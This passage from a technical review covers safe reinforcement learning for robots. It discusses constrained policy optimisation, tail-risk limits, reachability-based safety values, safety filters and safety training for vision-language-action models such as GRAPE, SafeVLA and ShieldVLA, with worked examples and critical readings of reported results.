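4. If no change within the region would bring the cost within the limit, it ignores reward and takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the predicted cost as much as possible.
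5. It checks the proposed change against the batch of runs and shortens it if the estimates break the limit.

In symbols, the third step finds the change $x$ in the parameters that solves

$$\max_x\ g_R^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + g_C^\top x \le b, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \rho.$$

The slopes $g_R$ and $g_C$ measure how much reward and cost change with each parameter, $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects the policy's actions, and $\rho$ is the size of the trust region.

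Suppose training can change only the arm's speed. Going faster earns more reward, but each extra 0.1 metres per second adds 1 to the expected cost, which has a limit of 2. The trust region allows the speed to change by at most 0.1 metres per second. If the current cost is 1.5, CPO raises the speed by 0.05. If the cost is 2.5, CPO lowers the speed by 0.05. If the cost is 3.5, the speed would have to fall by 0.15, which is outside the trust region. CPO then lowers the speed by 0.1 as a recovery step, and the predicted cost is 2.5, still over the limit.

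Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing the action with the new policy instead of the old one. The proof assumes that the trust-region problem has a solution and that the update solves it exactly, using true averages instead of estimates from a batch. CPO uses linear approximations and limited data, so the bound does not strictly apply to it. The bound also assumes that the cost function is correct.

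Even when its assumptions hold, the bound is weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is higher than any possible total once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would never break the limit if the starting policy was within it, but its steps would be too small to be practical. They instead suggest creating a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

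In their simulated tasks, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or became too cautious. But Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. CPO is also harder to implement, so it is mainly attractive when every intermediate policy during training has to be fairly safe.

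### Safe on average

All of these methods limit the average cost, so a policy can stay within the limit and still occasionally cause a disaster. If 99 runs do no harm and one has a cost of 100, the average is 1, which is within a limit of 2. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that the multiplier cannot correct this, because it depends only on the average. A policy that causes a little harm in every run leads to the same multiplier as one that causes a disaster in a few runs, if their average costs match.

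*Saute RL* shows how far apart the average and the worst runs can be. The table gives costs during training for a simulated car that drives to a goal past hazards. The last two columns give the costs that 90% and 99% of runs, respectively, did not exceed.

| Method | Average | 90% of runs | 99% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
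| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the worst runs | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control had a lower average than CPO and the plain Lagrangian method, but its worst runs were worse than theirs.

The fifth row uses *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst runs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines it as

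$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_u \Big\{ u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - u)\big] \Big\},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a run and $1-\alpha$ is the share of runs that count as the worst. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the worst five of the 100 runs above have costs of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 20, so the policy fails a limit of 2.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the chance that a run exceeds a given cost, much as TraCeS limits how often runs are unacceptable. If the developer allows 1% of runs to exceed that cost, the policy in the example passes whether its one bad run costs 100 or 10,000.

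Sauté adds the remaining safety allowance to the policy's input, so the policy can act more cautiously as the allowance runs out. Even so, its average safety cost of 0.2 must come from fewer than 1% of runs, and those runs must have an average cost above 20.

Limits on the worst runs need more data, because bad runs are rare. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening in each run, there is a 37% chance that a batch of 100 runs contains no accidents, which leaves the algorithm with no evidence of the risk. CVaR also depends on the size of the largest costs, which comparisons and safe/unsafe labels do not determine.

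### Asking whether it is already too late

A collision cost stays at zero until the collision, even though the collision may have become unavoidable some time earlier. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. For example, if an arm rushing at the glass needs ten centimetres to stop, it can no longer stop in time when it is eight centimetres away.

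*Reachability analysis* finds the states from which the robot can still avoid failure. It starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive when a state is safe and negative when it is a failure. For the arm, this could be the distance to the glass minus one centimetre. The *safety value* of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot does its best to stay safe from now on. Some policy can avoid failure forever if $V(s)$ is zero or more, but every policy eventually fails if it is negative. Because $V(s)$ is based on the minimum margin rather than the average, many safe steps cannot make up for one collision.

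The value can be worked out backwards, since it is either the current margin or the value of the best next state $s'$, whichever is smaller:

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Suppose the arm is moving too fast to stop in time. Whatever it does, its margin over the next four steps will be 13, 8, 3 and −2 centimetres, and will then stay at −2. All four states have a value of −2, even though the first three look safe.

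A network cannot reliably learn $V$ from this rule, because repeated updates need not settle on one answer. Researchers therefore use a discounted version, which does settle:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Tayal and Nambi (2026) use this rule to train VLAs in *ShieldVLA*. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies reachability to humanoid robots, notes that the discounted value approaches the exact one as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If $\gamma$ is too low, the result can be dangerously wrong. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four values in the example are 0.8, −0.55, −1.5 and −2, so the first state counts as safe although a collision is certain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its value is about −1.7, so it counts as unsafe. A robot that takes 50 steps a second needs a $\gamma$ very close to 1 to look even a second ahead.

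A stricter version also allows for outside disturbances, such as somebody nudging the glass. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a game in which the robot tries to keep the margin high and the disturbance is always the one that lowers it most. The developer has to decide how strong the disturbance can be. If a person could push the glass into the arm at any moment, no state near the glass would count as safe, and the robot would never get the cup to the shelf.

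Reachability suits human judgement because an evaluator only has to recognise whether a given moment is a failure, not judge how much worse 97 collisions are than one. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the margin as a classification problem. A classifier detects failures inside a world model trained on camera images, and the system works out which states lead to them. This helped keep a real robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag and toppling objects. People could train such a classifier by labelling single moments as safe or unsafe.

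Learning $V$ gives up the exact guarantee. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cautions that learned versions need many samples and that later training can overwrite what a network learned earlier, which makes safety hard to guarantee with limited training. Errors in a world model also carry over to any value learned inside it. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a world model with no data from a danger zone predicted that the robot would drive into it and then jump to a safe place.

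### Filters that correct the policy's actions

A developer can also use the safety value after training, in a *safety filter* that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a common design that combines the safety value with a fallback policy that steers the robot away from failure. The ordinary policy controls the robot while the value is well above zero, and the fallback policy takes over when the next action would bring the value too low. The same filter can protect any policy, so a developer does not have to retrain a VLA to use it.

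Other filters adjust the proposed action instead of replacing it. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. It uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter requires roughly that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

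where $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may therefore approach the edge, but ever more slowly.

For example, let $h$ be the distance to the glass minus five centimetres, and let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. When the arm is 15 centimetres from the glass, $h$ is 10, so the arm may approach at up to 20 centimetres a second. If the policy outputs a speed of 30 centimetres a second, the filter reduces it to 20. At six centimetres from the glass, the arm may approach at only two centimetres a second. The arm never gets closer than five centimetres, but only if the filter has the correct position of the glass and the arm moves as commanded.

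### Letting people tune a filter

The constants in such a filter determine how cautious the robot is, and people may be good at choosing them. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used a person's preferences to set four constants in the filter for a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. One constant controls how fast the robot may approach an obstacle, another allows for the robot not moving exactly as commanded, and two allow for errors in the measured positions of the obstacles.

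The researchers prove that if the allowances for measurement error are large enough, the robot can enter the forbidden zone only by a limited amount, which depends on how much its movements differ from its commands. But the allowances have to cover the worst case, and in simulation a filter with such allowances was so cautious that the robot failed to make progress.

They therefore let a user search for better settings:

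1. The robot tries three combinations of settings.
2. The user says which runs they prefer and labels each one safe or unsafe.
3. A statistical model estimates how much the user would like every other combination, and how uncertain each estimate is.
4. The system chooses three new combinations. It skips any whose estimated score, minus half a standard deviation, is below the threshold for "safe".

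The search took 30 rounds in simulation, seven with the real robot in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 runs. With the final settings, the robot got past the obstacles outdoors. The researchers also tried these settings on other obstacle arrangements.

This is a promising way to use preferences because every option the user can choose includes a filter. A user who prefers fast runs can make the robot pass closer to obstacles but cannot teach it to ignore them, which could happen with a reward model trained on the same preferences.

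However, the user could choose controllers that lacked a full guarantee. The researchers estimated that one of the allowances for measurement error had to be 0.485 to cover the worst case, but the search considered values only up to 0.05. In the laboratory, the user preferred a value of 0. The researchers acknowledge relaxing the guarantee and report "minor safety violations" in the simulated search. They could accept this because a wrong setting was undesirable but unlikely to be catastrophic. For a robot arm near a person's face, it would be better to offer only settings that satisfy the proof, even if the robot is slower.

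The method also depends on a barrier function that the researchers wrote by hand, using the distance and direction to each obstacle. This lets people tune how far an arm stays from the glass, but only if someone has included the glass as an obstacle.

### An image model as an early warning

Writing a margin by hand for every hazard would take a lot of work, so a developer might hope a general image model can recognise danger before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this without any human judgments of the driving, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption.

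Simulated cars were trained with PPO-Lagrangian and an average cost limit of 25. In the new version, CLIP compared pictures of the scene with safe captions, such as "the car is navigating traffic safely with proper spacing", and dangerous ones, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The safe score added a small bonus to the reward. The average dangerous score was included in the update of the Lagrange multiplier, so that the penalty on cost could rise when the scene looked dangerous.

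The table shows the share of test runs with a cost above 100, which is four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming call these runs catastrophes. The three MetaDrive settings differ in traffic density and map size.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |
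| Bullet, car among hazards | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The Hard policies trained without CLIP broke even their average cost limit in testing. Since 31.6% of their runs had a cost above 100, their average cost must have been above 31.6, which is over the limit.

CLIP lowered the catastrophe rate on Hard by 12.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 21.8. Nine of the ten matched training runs had fewer catastrophes with CLIP. But when Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, the catastrophe rate differed by 11.5 points on the four random seeds that both sets shared, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. On Easy, all three training runs did worse with CLIP, and the researchers could not explain why. All three sets of captions lowered the rate on Hard and raised it on Easy.

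Some of the gain on Hard may come from cars that hardly drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of the test drives had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. The bonus may have contributed. It was meant to shrink when CLIP could not clearly distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones, but in separate checks on Hard, its typical weight was 90% to 98% of the maximum. A nearly constant bonus for every step can favour longer drives over finished ones, although Tetteh and Fleming did not test this explanation.

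The dangerous score had almost no effect on the multiplier. It never contributed more than 0.005 to an update, while the average cost typically differed from the limit by about 15. When the researchers recalculated the updates without the score, the multiplier changed by less than 0.0004 in every run.

To test whether CLIP could recognise danger in advance, the researchers used a racing simulation and looked at the 1 to 40 steps (up to 1.6 seconds) before each contact with a barrier. They measured how often a moment shortly before contact got a higher danger score than another moment without contact. Guessing would give 50%, and all 96 results were between 15% and 50%, so the danger scores were, if anything, lower just before a collision. They did not run this test in MetaDrive, where CLIP may have given some warning.

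A low cost in the racing simulation can also be misleading, because a policy could look safer by standing still. None of the 1,000 test runs completed the first of the course's seven stages. Across six methods, average cost closely tracked distance travelled (correlation 0.98), though two methods that drove much farther than the rest account for much of this. CLIP policies looked safer or less safe depending on the comparison. They had catastrophes in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.5% for policies trained with matching settings and 18.3% for policies trained with different ones.

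The algorithm averaged the danger scores over 20,000 steps before each update to the multiplier. This erased the information about when the danger occurred, and even a perfect image model would not have prevented that. A developer who has a signal that rises before accidents should use it at each step, for example as the margin in a safety value. The developer should also report both how far the robot got and how much harm it did.

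## Results on large vision-language-action models

Most of the policies described so far were small networks that started from random movements. A VLA has already learned from demonstrations and can put a cup on a shelf at least some of the time, so safety training has to change how it moves without making it forget the task. Some researchers have tried training the model to favour the better of two runs, and others have tried maximising reward within an explicit limit on unsafe behaviour.

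### Training directly on preferred runs

Ordinary RLHF first trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, which can be slow and unstable for large models. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, replaces both steps with a single loss. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy. For any reward $r$, the best policy under this objective gives a run $\zeta$ the probability

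$$\pi(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)\,e^{r(\zeta)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(\zeta) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\zeta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

So a policy already contains a reward, which depends on how much likelier the policy has made each run. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. If both runs have the same starting state and instruction, $Z$ cancels, and the loss for a preferred run $\zeta_w$ and a rejected run $\zeta_l$ is

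$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \left[\ln \frac{\pi(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)} - \ln \frac{\pi(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right]\right).$$

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, apply this loss to whole robot runs. The probability of a run also depends on physics, but physics is the same for both policies and drops out of each ratio. What remains is a sum over the actions:

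$$\ln \frac{\pi(\zeta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

Suppose each run has 100 actions, and training has made every action in the better run 10% more likely and every action in the worse run 10% less likely. The log ratios of new to old probability sum to 9.5 for the better run and −10.5 for the worse one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy now implies that the better run is preferred with probability $\sigma(2.0)$, or 88%. Before training, both sums were 0 and the probability was 50%.

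The derivation is exact only if actions have no random effects, because a policy chooses its actions but does not control chance outcomes such as a lucky bounce. DPO also has the same credit assignment problem as a reward model. It raises the probability of every action in the preferred run, including one that brushes against the glass if the other run was worse. Even so, training on whole runs worked better than training on single steps in GRAPE. On 30 real tasks, the model succeeded 32.3% of the time after training on demonstrations alone, 39.3% after DPO on single steps, and 50.3% after GRAPE's training on whole runs.

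### Why flow models are harder to train this way

Computing the sums above requires the probability of every action. OpenVLA, the model that GRAPE trains, writes each action as seven tokens and gives each token a probability, so the log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its seven tokens. A flow-matching model does not output these probabilities. To find the exact probability of a sequence of actions, a developer would have to track how much the network stretches or squeezes the space of possible actions as it turns noise into movement, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

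Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, uses a cheaper substitute based on the flow-matching training loss. With $x_u = (1-u)\,\epsilon + uA$ for the same mixture of noise $\epsilon$ and actions $A$ as in training, the substitute for the log-probability of a chunk is

$$\ln \tilde p(A) = -\tfrac14 \sum_u \big\| v(x_u) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's predicted direction from the noise to the chunk and $u$ takes four values between 0 and 1. A chunk scores highly if the network points accurately towards it, because those are the chunks it tends to generate. The exact link between this error and the probability includes a factor that varies with the noise and the chunk. Liu drops the factor and relies on $\beta$ to make up for it, which a constant can do only roughly.

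The results don't show that the substitute helps. Liu trained π0.5, a flow-matching model from Physical Intelligence, and tested it on four sets of simulated tabletop tasks. Its average success rate was 98.0%, 1.15 points above the original model's published average. But when Liu re-ran the original, its success rates were identical to the trained model's on all four sets. Training was stable and did no visible damage, but the original already succeeded 98% of the time, so it had little room to improve. DPO on OpenVLA, which had more room, raised the average from 62.8% to 73.2%.

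In these experiments, Liu generated the preference pairs by running the policies with added noise, and nobody judged which actions were better. Liu measured only whether the policies succeeded. CrossVLA therefore shows that developers can run DPO on a flow-matching model, but not that doing so prevents accidents.

### Fewer collisions, with models as judges

GRAPE did train for safety, though models took the place of people here too. Zhang and colleagues considered human ranking too slow and expensive. In their system, a vision-language model splits a task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it and putting it down. Other models find key points in the camera image, and GPT-4o writes cost functions for each stage based on those points. The total score of a run is

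$$0.01 \ln \pi(\zeta) + 0.01\, e^{-(C_1 + \dots + C_S)} + 2 \times \text{success},$$

where $C_1$ to $C_S$ are the costs of the stages and success is 1 or 0. The first term favours runs that the policy itself finds likely. The system scores five runs of each task and trains on the best and the worst. To make the model safer, the researchers lowered the threshold for collision costs.

The weights make it hard to tell how much safety affected the ranking. If costs are never negative, the middle term is at most 0.01. A successful run that hits an obstacle would then usually rank above a harmless failure, and the ranking of two successes would often depend on the policy's existing tendencies. The researchers say they chose the weights so that the three terms contribute comparably, which is possible only if some costs are well below zero.

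They trained three versions of the model, each with a different objective, and compared them with the model trained on demonstrations alone.

| Training | Collisions, real robot | Success, real robot | Collisions, simulated | Success, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Preferences for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Preferences for speed | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
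| Preferences for finishing the task | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

GRAPE reports a 37% reduction in collisions, the average of 44% on the real robot and 31% in simulation. Part of this reduction came from greater skill, since the version trained only to finish the task also collided less. On the real robot, that version accounts for 14.7 points of the 23.5-point fall. Ranking for safety accounts for the other 8.8 points, but it lowered the success rate by about four points compared with the task version. In simulation, safety ranking accounts for a larger share of the fall, 13.5 of the 20.5 points.

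The version trained for speed collided more often on the real robot than the original model, so the choice of objective matters. But even the safest version collided in 30% of real runs. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes methods like GRAPE as shaping a policy's objective rather than enforcing a hard constraint. DPO makes the better of two runs more likely, even when that run also hits the obstacle.

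### Learning from takeovers

GRAPE needs pairs of runs that start from the same state. These are difficult to arrange outside a laboratory, where a robot that has knocked over a glass cannot go back and try again. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses human takeovers instead. An operator watches the robot and takes control when it gets into difficulty. The system labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, and the robot's other actions, the operator's corrections and the original demonstrations as desirable.

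Write $r = \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$ for how much likelier training has made an action, and $z$ for a measure of how far the whole policy has moved from the starting one. Training then increases

$$\sigma(r - z)\ \text{for desirable actions}, \qquad \sigma(z - r)\ \text{for undesirable ones}.$$

The researchers also adjust the weight of each action, because token probabilities are a poor measure of physical distance. A token for a position one millimetre off counts as just as wrong as a token for a position half a metre off. Their method gives more weight to desirable actions that are far from the policy's predictions, and to undesirable actions that are still close to them.

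In the real-robot demonstrations, a window of ten actions lasted half a second. An operator may need at least that long to react, so the label may miss the action that caused the trouble. If the operator hesitates before taking over, the robot would also learn that the original mistake was acceptable. A longer window would catch more mistakes but would also penalise more actions that were harmless.

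On four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 40.5% to 48%. Training with GRAPE's loss on the same takeover data gave 41.5%. Xia and colleagues also tried DPO with artificial bad actions, made by adding noise to the policy's output, and success fell to 37.0%. They attribute the drop to the lack of real mistakes to learn from. This result is a reason for caution about Liu's noisy pairs, although those did help OpenVLA. When a real robot had to fit a square piece onto a peg, success rose from 65% to 85% in tests of 20 runs each.

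People supplied the training signal here, but they judged whether the robot needed help with the task rather than whether its movements were safe. The main results are success rates and the share of the work operators had to take over, which fell during training. Fewer takeovers could mean fewer dangerous movements or just fewer clumsy ones. If operators recorded why they stepped in, for example "about to hit the glass" or "lost its grip", developers could count the dangerous and clumsy cases separately and penalize the dangerous ones in training.

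### Learning from experience

Amin and colleagues improve π∗0.6, a flow-matching model, without calculating any action probabilities. People label each real run as a success or a failure, and experts can take over to correct mistakes. From these runs, a second network learns to predict a run's remaining reward, which is roughly minus the number of steps until success. The *advantage* of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the network had predicted:

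$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts that the cup will reach the shelf in 300 steps. If the arm moves for 50 steps and the network then predicts 230 more, the advantage is $-50 - 230 + 300 = 20$, so the arm is ahead of schedule. If the arm instead swings wide of the glass during those 50 steps and the network then predicts 260 more, the advantage is −10.

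The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, but an extra input marks each one as better or worse than expected. When running the policy on the robot, developers set this input to "better". The training loss is the same kind that flow-matching models already use, so training doesn't require the action probabilities that these models lack.

This more than doubled the amount of work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These are strong results for human feedback applied to a large model on physical robots, but the feedback concerned whether the task succeeded. Near misses carry no penalty, and a careful detour counts as worse than expected unless the network has learned that the short route often ends in failure.

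### SafeVLA: a limit based on coded rules

SafeVLA uses the Lagrangian method to keep a VLA within a safety limit. It starts from SPOC, a model that had learned from simulated demonstrations to drive a robot around a house and operate its arm. SPOC chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres forward or turning the gripper by 10 degrees, so its action probabilities are easy to compute.

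The scenes came from a collection of 150,000 generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects. Five rules, written as computer code, detect violations:

- **Corner:** the robot collides with something in a tight space.
- **Blind spot:** the robot hits an object that it saw recently but cannot see now.
- **Fragile collection:** the robot disturbs objects in a dense group.
- **Critical point:** the robot disturbs an unstable object. The simulator finds these by giving every object a tiny push.
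- **Dangerous equipment:** the robot touches an item on a list of hazardous objects.

Each violation carries a penalty of 1. When a violation extends over several steps, such as reaching for one object and toppling its neighbours, the last step receives the whole penalty. People chose the rules but did not judge any runs.

The researchers set the limit at 20% of the average number of violations by FLaRe, a version of SPOC trained by reinforcement learning only to complete tasks. The limit was about 2.3 violations per run on the navigation task. Choosing the limit this way guarantees a large improvement over FLaRe if training works, but it didn't require the researchers to decide whether two violations per run are acceptable in a home.

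The table gives average cost, with the success rate in brackets. The fixed-penalty version subtracts a set amount of reward for each violation.

| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (SPOC) | 13.504 (43.0%) | 10.288 (86.0%) | 13.970 (14.0%) |
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 12.356 (82.2%) | 7.076 (91.2%) | 43.364 (60.5%) |
| Task reward with fixed penalty | 4.755 (75.0%) | 7.496 (91.8%) | 18.190 (45.0%) |
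| SafeVLA | 1.854 (86.5%) | 0.372 (92.8%) | 8.084 (63.7%) |

SafeVLA reports an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This figure is based on the sum of the costs on three tasks, which fell from 62.8 to 10.3, so it mostly reflects the combined task. The reductions on the individual tasks were 85%, 95% and 81%. Another table gives SafeVLA's cost on the combined task as 8.984, which would make the overall reduction 82%. The improvement is large either way, and success rose slightly on all three tasks. But SafeVLA still had eight violations per run on the combined task, which would be far too many in a real kitchen.

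The fixed penalty reduced cost on two tasks but also lowered their success rates, and it did not improve safety on the pick-up task. The researchers also tried several penalty sizes, but none that kept the cost within the limit achieved as high a success rate as the adjustable multiplier.

Safety training doesn't always preserve skill so well. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) trains a VLA not to injure people. The best of six settings still produced unsafe actions 9.67% of the time in the paper's safety tests. On ordinary tasks with one simulated robot, the training lowered the model's average score from 73.7% to 63.5% in one version of the test and from 54.9% to 52.0% in another.

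### What SafeVLA learned

SafeVLA's results depended heavily on its training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in single rooms without the risky arrangements, its safety cost on the navigation task rose from 1.854 to 5.01, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The rooms were simpler as well as less risky, so the test can't separate the two effects. Still, the result suggests that a good algorithm is not enough if the training data contain few hazards.

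The improvement was also uneven across the rules. In one comparison, corners and blind spots made up 11.52 of FLaRe's total cost of 12.01, and SafeVLA reduced that part to 1.63. But SafeVLA's cost for touching dangerous equipment was 0.065 per run, compared with 0.020 for FLaRe. A difference this small could be due to chance, but the limit would not prevent a real increase, because touching a hot stove adds the same cost as bumping into a wall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real use would need costs weighted by severity. The separate limits suggested earlier for different degrees of harm would also make this distinction.

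To test how the models behave when they fail, the researchers used unfamiliar goals and instructions that caused almost every run to fail. FLaRe's average cost was 71.68, and SafeVLA's was 2.20. FLaRe kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then mostly stop. Stopping is good behavior for a lost robot, but this result is weaker evidence of how safely SafeVLA moves while carrying out a task.

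In another test, the researchers used GPT-4 to examine unsafe runs and propose five new rules, such as not knocking any object over. SafeVLA had not been trained on these rules, but its total cost under them was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, the original rules already covered at least 95% of the violations of each new one, so the result is less impressive than it seems. Changes in appearance caused more trouble, with the cost on the combined task rising from about 9 to 15 when the researchers recoloured walls, floors and other surfaces.

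The researchers also ran the trained policy on a physical two-armed robot that had to pick up an object. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they published videos, but no success rate or collision count. A separate model converted the camera images into object positions for the policy. The trial therefore shows that the learned behaviour can work on real hardware when another model locates the objects, but it did not test whether the policy can recognise a hazard in a real camera image.

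### ShieldVLA: a model judge and a switch

In SafeVLA, the multiplier puts the same price on cost everywhere, even when the robot is far from any hazard. Tayal and Nambi argue that this makes the policy too cautious in safe places and still allows violations elsewhere. Their method, ShieldVLA, learns a safety value that estimates how close the robot will come to failure after a given action, and uses it as a switch:

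- If the value is above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward.
- If the value is at or below the threshold, training ignores the task and pushes the policy towards actions with a higher safety value.

The arm therefore learns to move as efficiently as it can when it is far from the glass. When it is about to hit the glass, it learns only how to avoid the collision. The switch is used during training, and the finished policy runs without it.

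The safety value needs a margin for every camera image. In SafeVLA, code would supply this, but ShieldVLA uses an openly available vision-language model with eight billion parameters. For the simulated wheeled robot, the model judge answers five questions about each image, each with a score from 0 to 1:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 |
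| Is there contact, or is contact imminent? | 5 |
| Could part of an obstacle be hidden? | 2 |
| How little room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

The weighted scores add up to a severity $\rho$ between 0 and 19. For example, an image that scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3 has a severity of $3 + 2.4 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 7.8$.

This number doesn't yet indicate whether the image is safe, so Tayal and Nambi calibrate it with one label per run for whether anything unsafe happened. They copy the label onto every image in the run and fit

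$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(a\rho + b), \qquad \text{margin} = -(a\rho + b).$$

With the invented values $a = 0.5$ and $b = -3$, the image above has a 71% chance of being unsafe and a margin of −0.9. As with RLSF, copying the label marks the harmless start of a run as unsafe if the robot hits something at the end. But here the labels determine only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so the system can't learn from them that a particular harmless movement is dangerous.

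The simulator supplies these labels wherever the paper states their source, but a person could easily do so instead. The calibration data for the wheeled robot came from 256 runs, which a person could label in about two hours at half a minute each. However, about 41% of the image frames or runs in that data involved a violation, and a robot with rarer violations would need many more runs.

### What the switch and the judge contributed

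The next table compares SafeVLA and ShieldVLA in five simulated environments. A run counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
| Wheeled robot in a room | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| SafeVLA's navigation task | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
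| SafeVLA's combined task | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduces cost by 57% on average, but the five reductions in the table average about 47%, and the sum of the costs falls by 55%. ShieldVLA still did better than SafeVLA on both measures on every task. The smallest reduction, 21%, was on the navigation task that SafeVLA was designed for. On the arm task, which is the closest to the cup and the glass, even ShieldVLA failed or broke the safety rule in 55% of runs.

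One experiment with the wheeled robot replaced the switch with an adjustable penalty but kept the safety value and the model judge. This version had a safety cost of 7.80, compared with 6.90 for the full method and 14.6 for SafeVLA. Most of the extra safety therefore came from the new safety value and its training signal. The switch mainly helped the robot complete its tasks, raising success from 33% to 54%.

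The model judge's contribution is less clear. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced its scores with a simple signal of whether the robot had collided.

| Environment | Cost, collision signal | Cost, model judge | Success, collision signal | Success, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a room | 2.80 | 6.90 | 31% | 54% |
| SafeVLA's navigation task | 1.60 | 1.44 | 65% | 68% |
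| SafeVLA's combined task | 7.14 | 5.50 | 60% | 49% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 1.20 | 3.50 | 25% | 45% |

With the collision signal, the wheeled robot and the arm were safer but completed far fewer runs. Tayal and Nambi explain that a signal that changes only at contact gives the policy no guidance when the robot is further away, so the switch turns on too early and keeps the robot from working. A developer who cares mostly about the glass might still prefer the collision signal for the arm. The pattern was reversed on the combined task, where the judge reduced the safety cost but also success.

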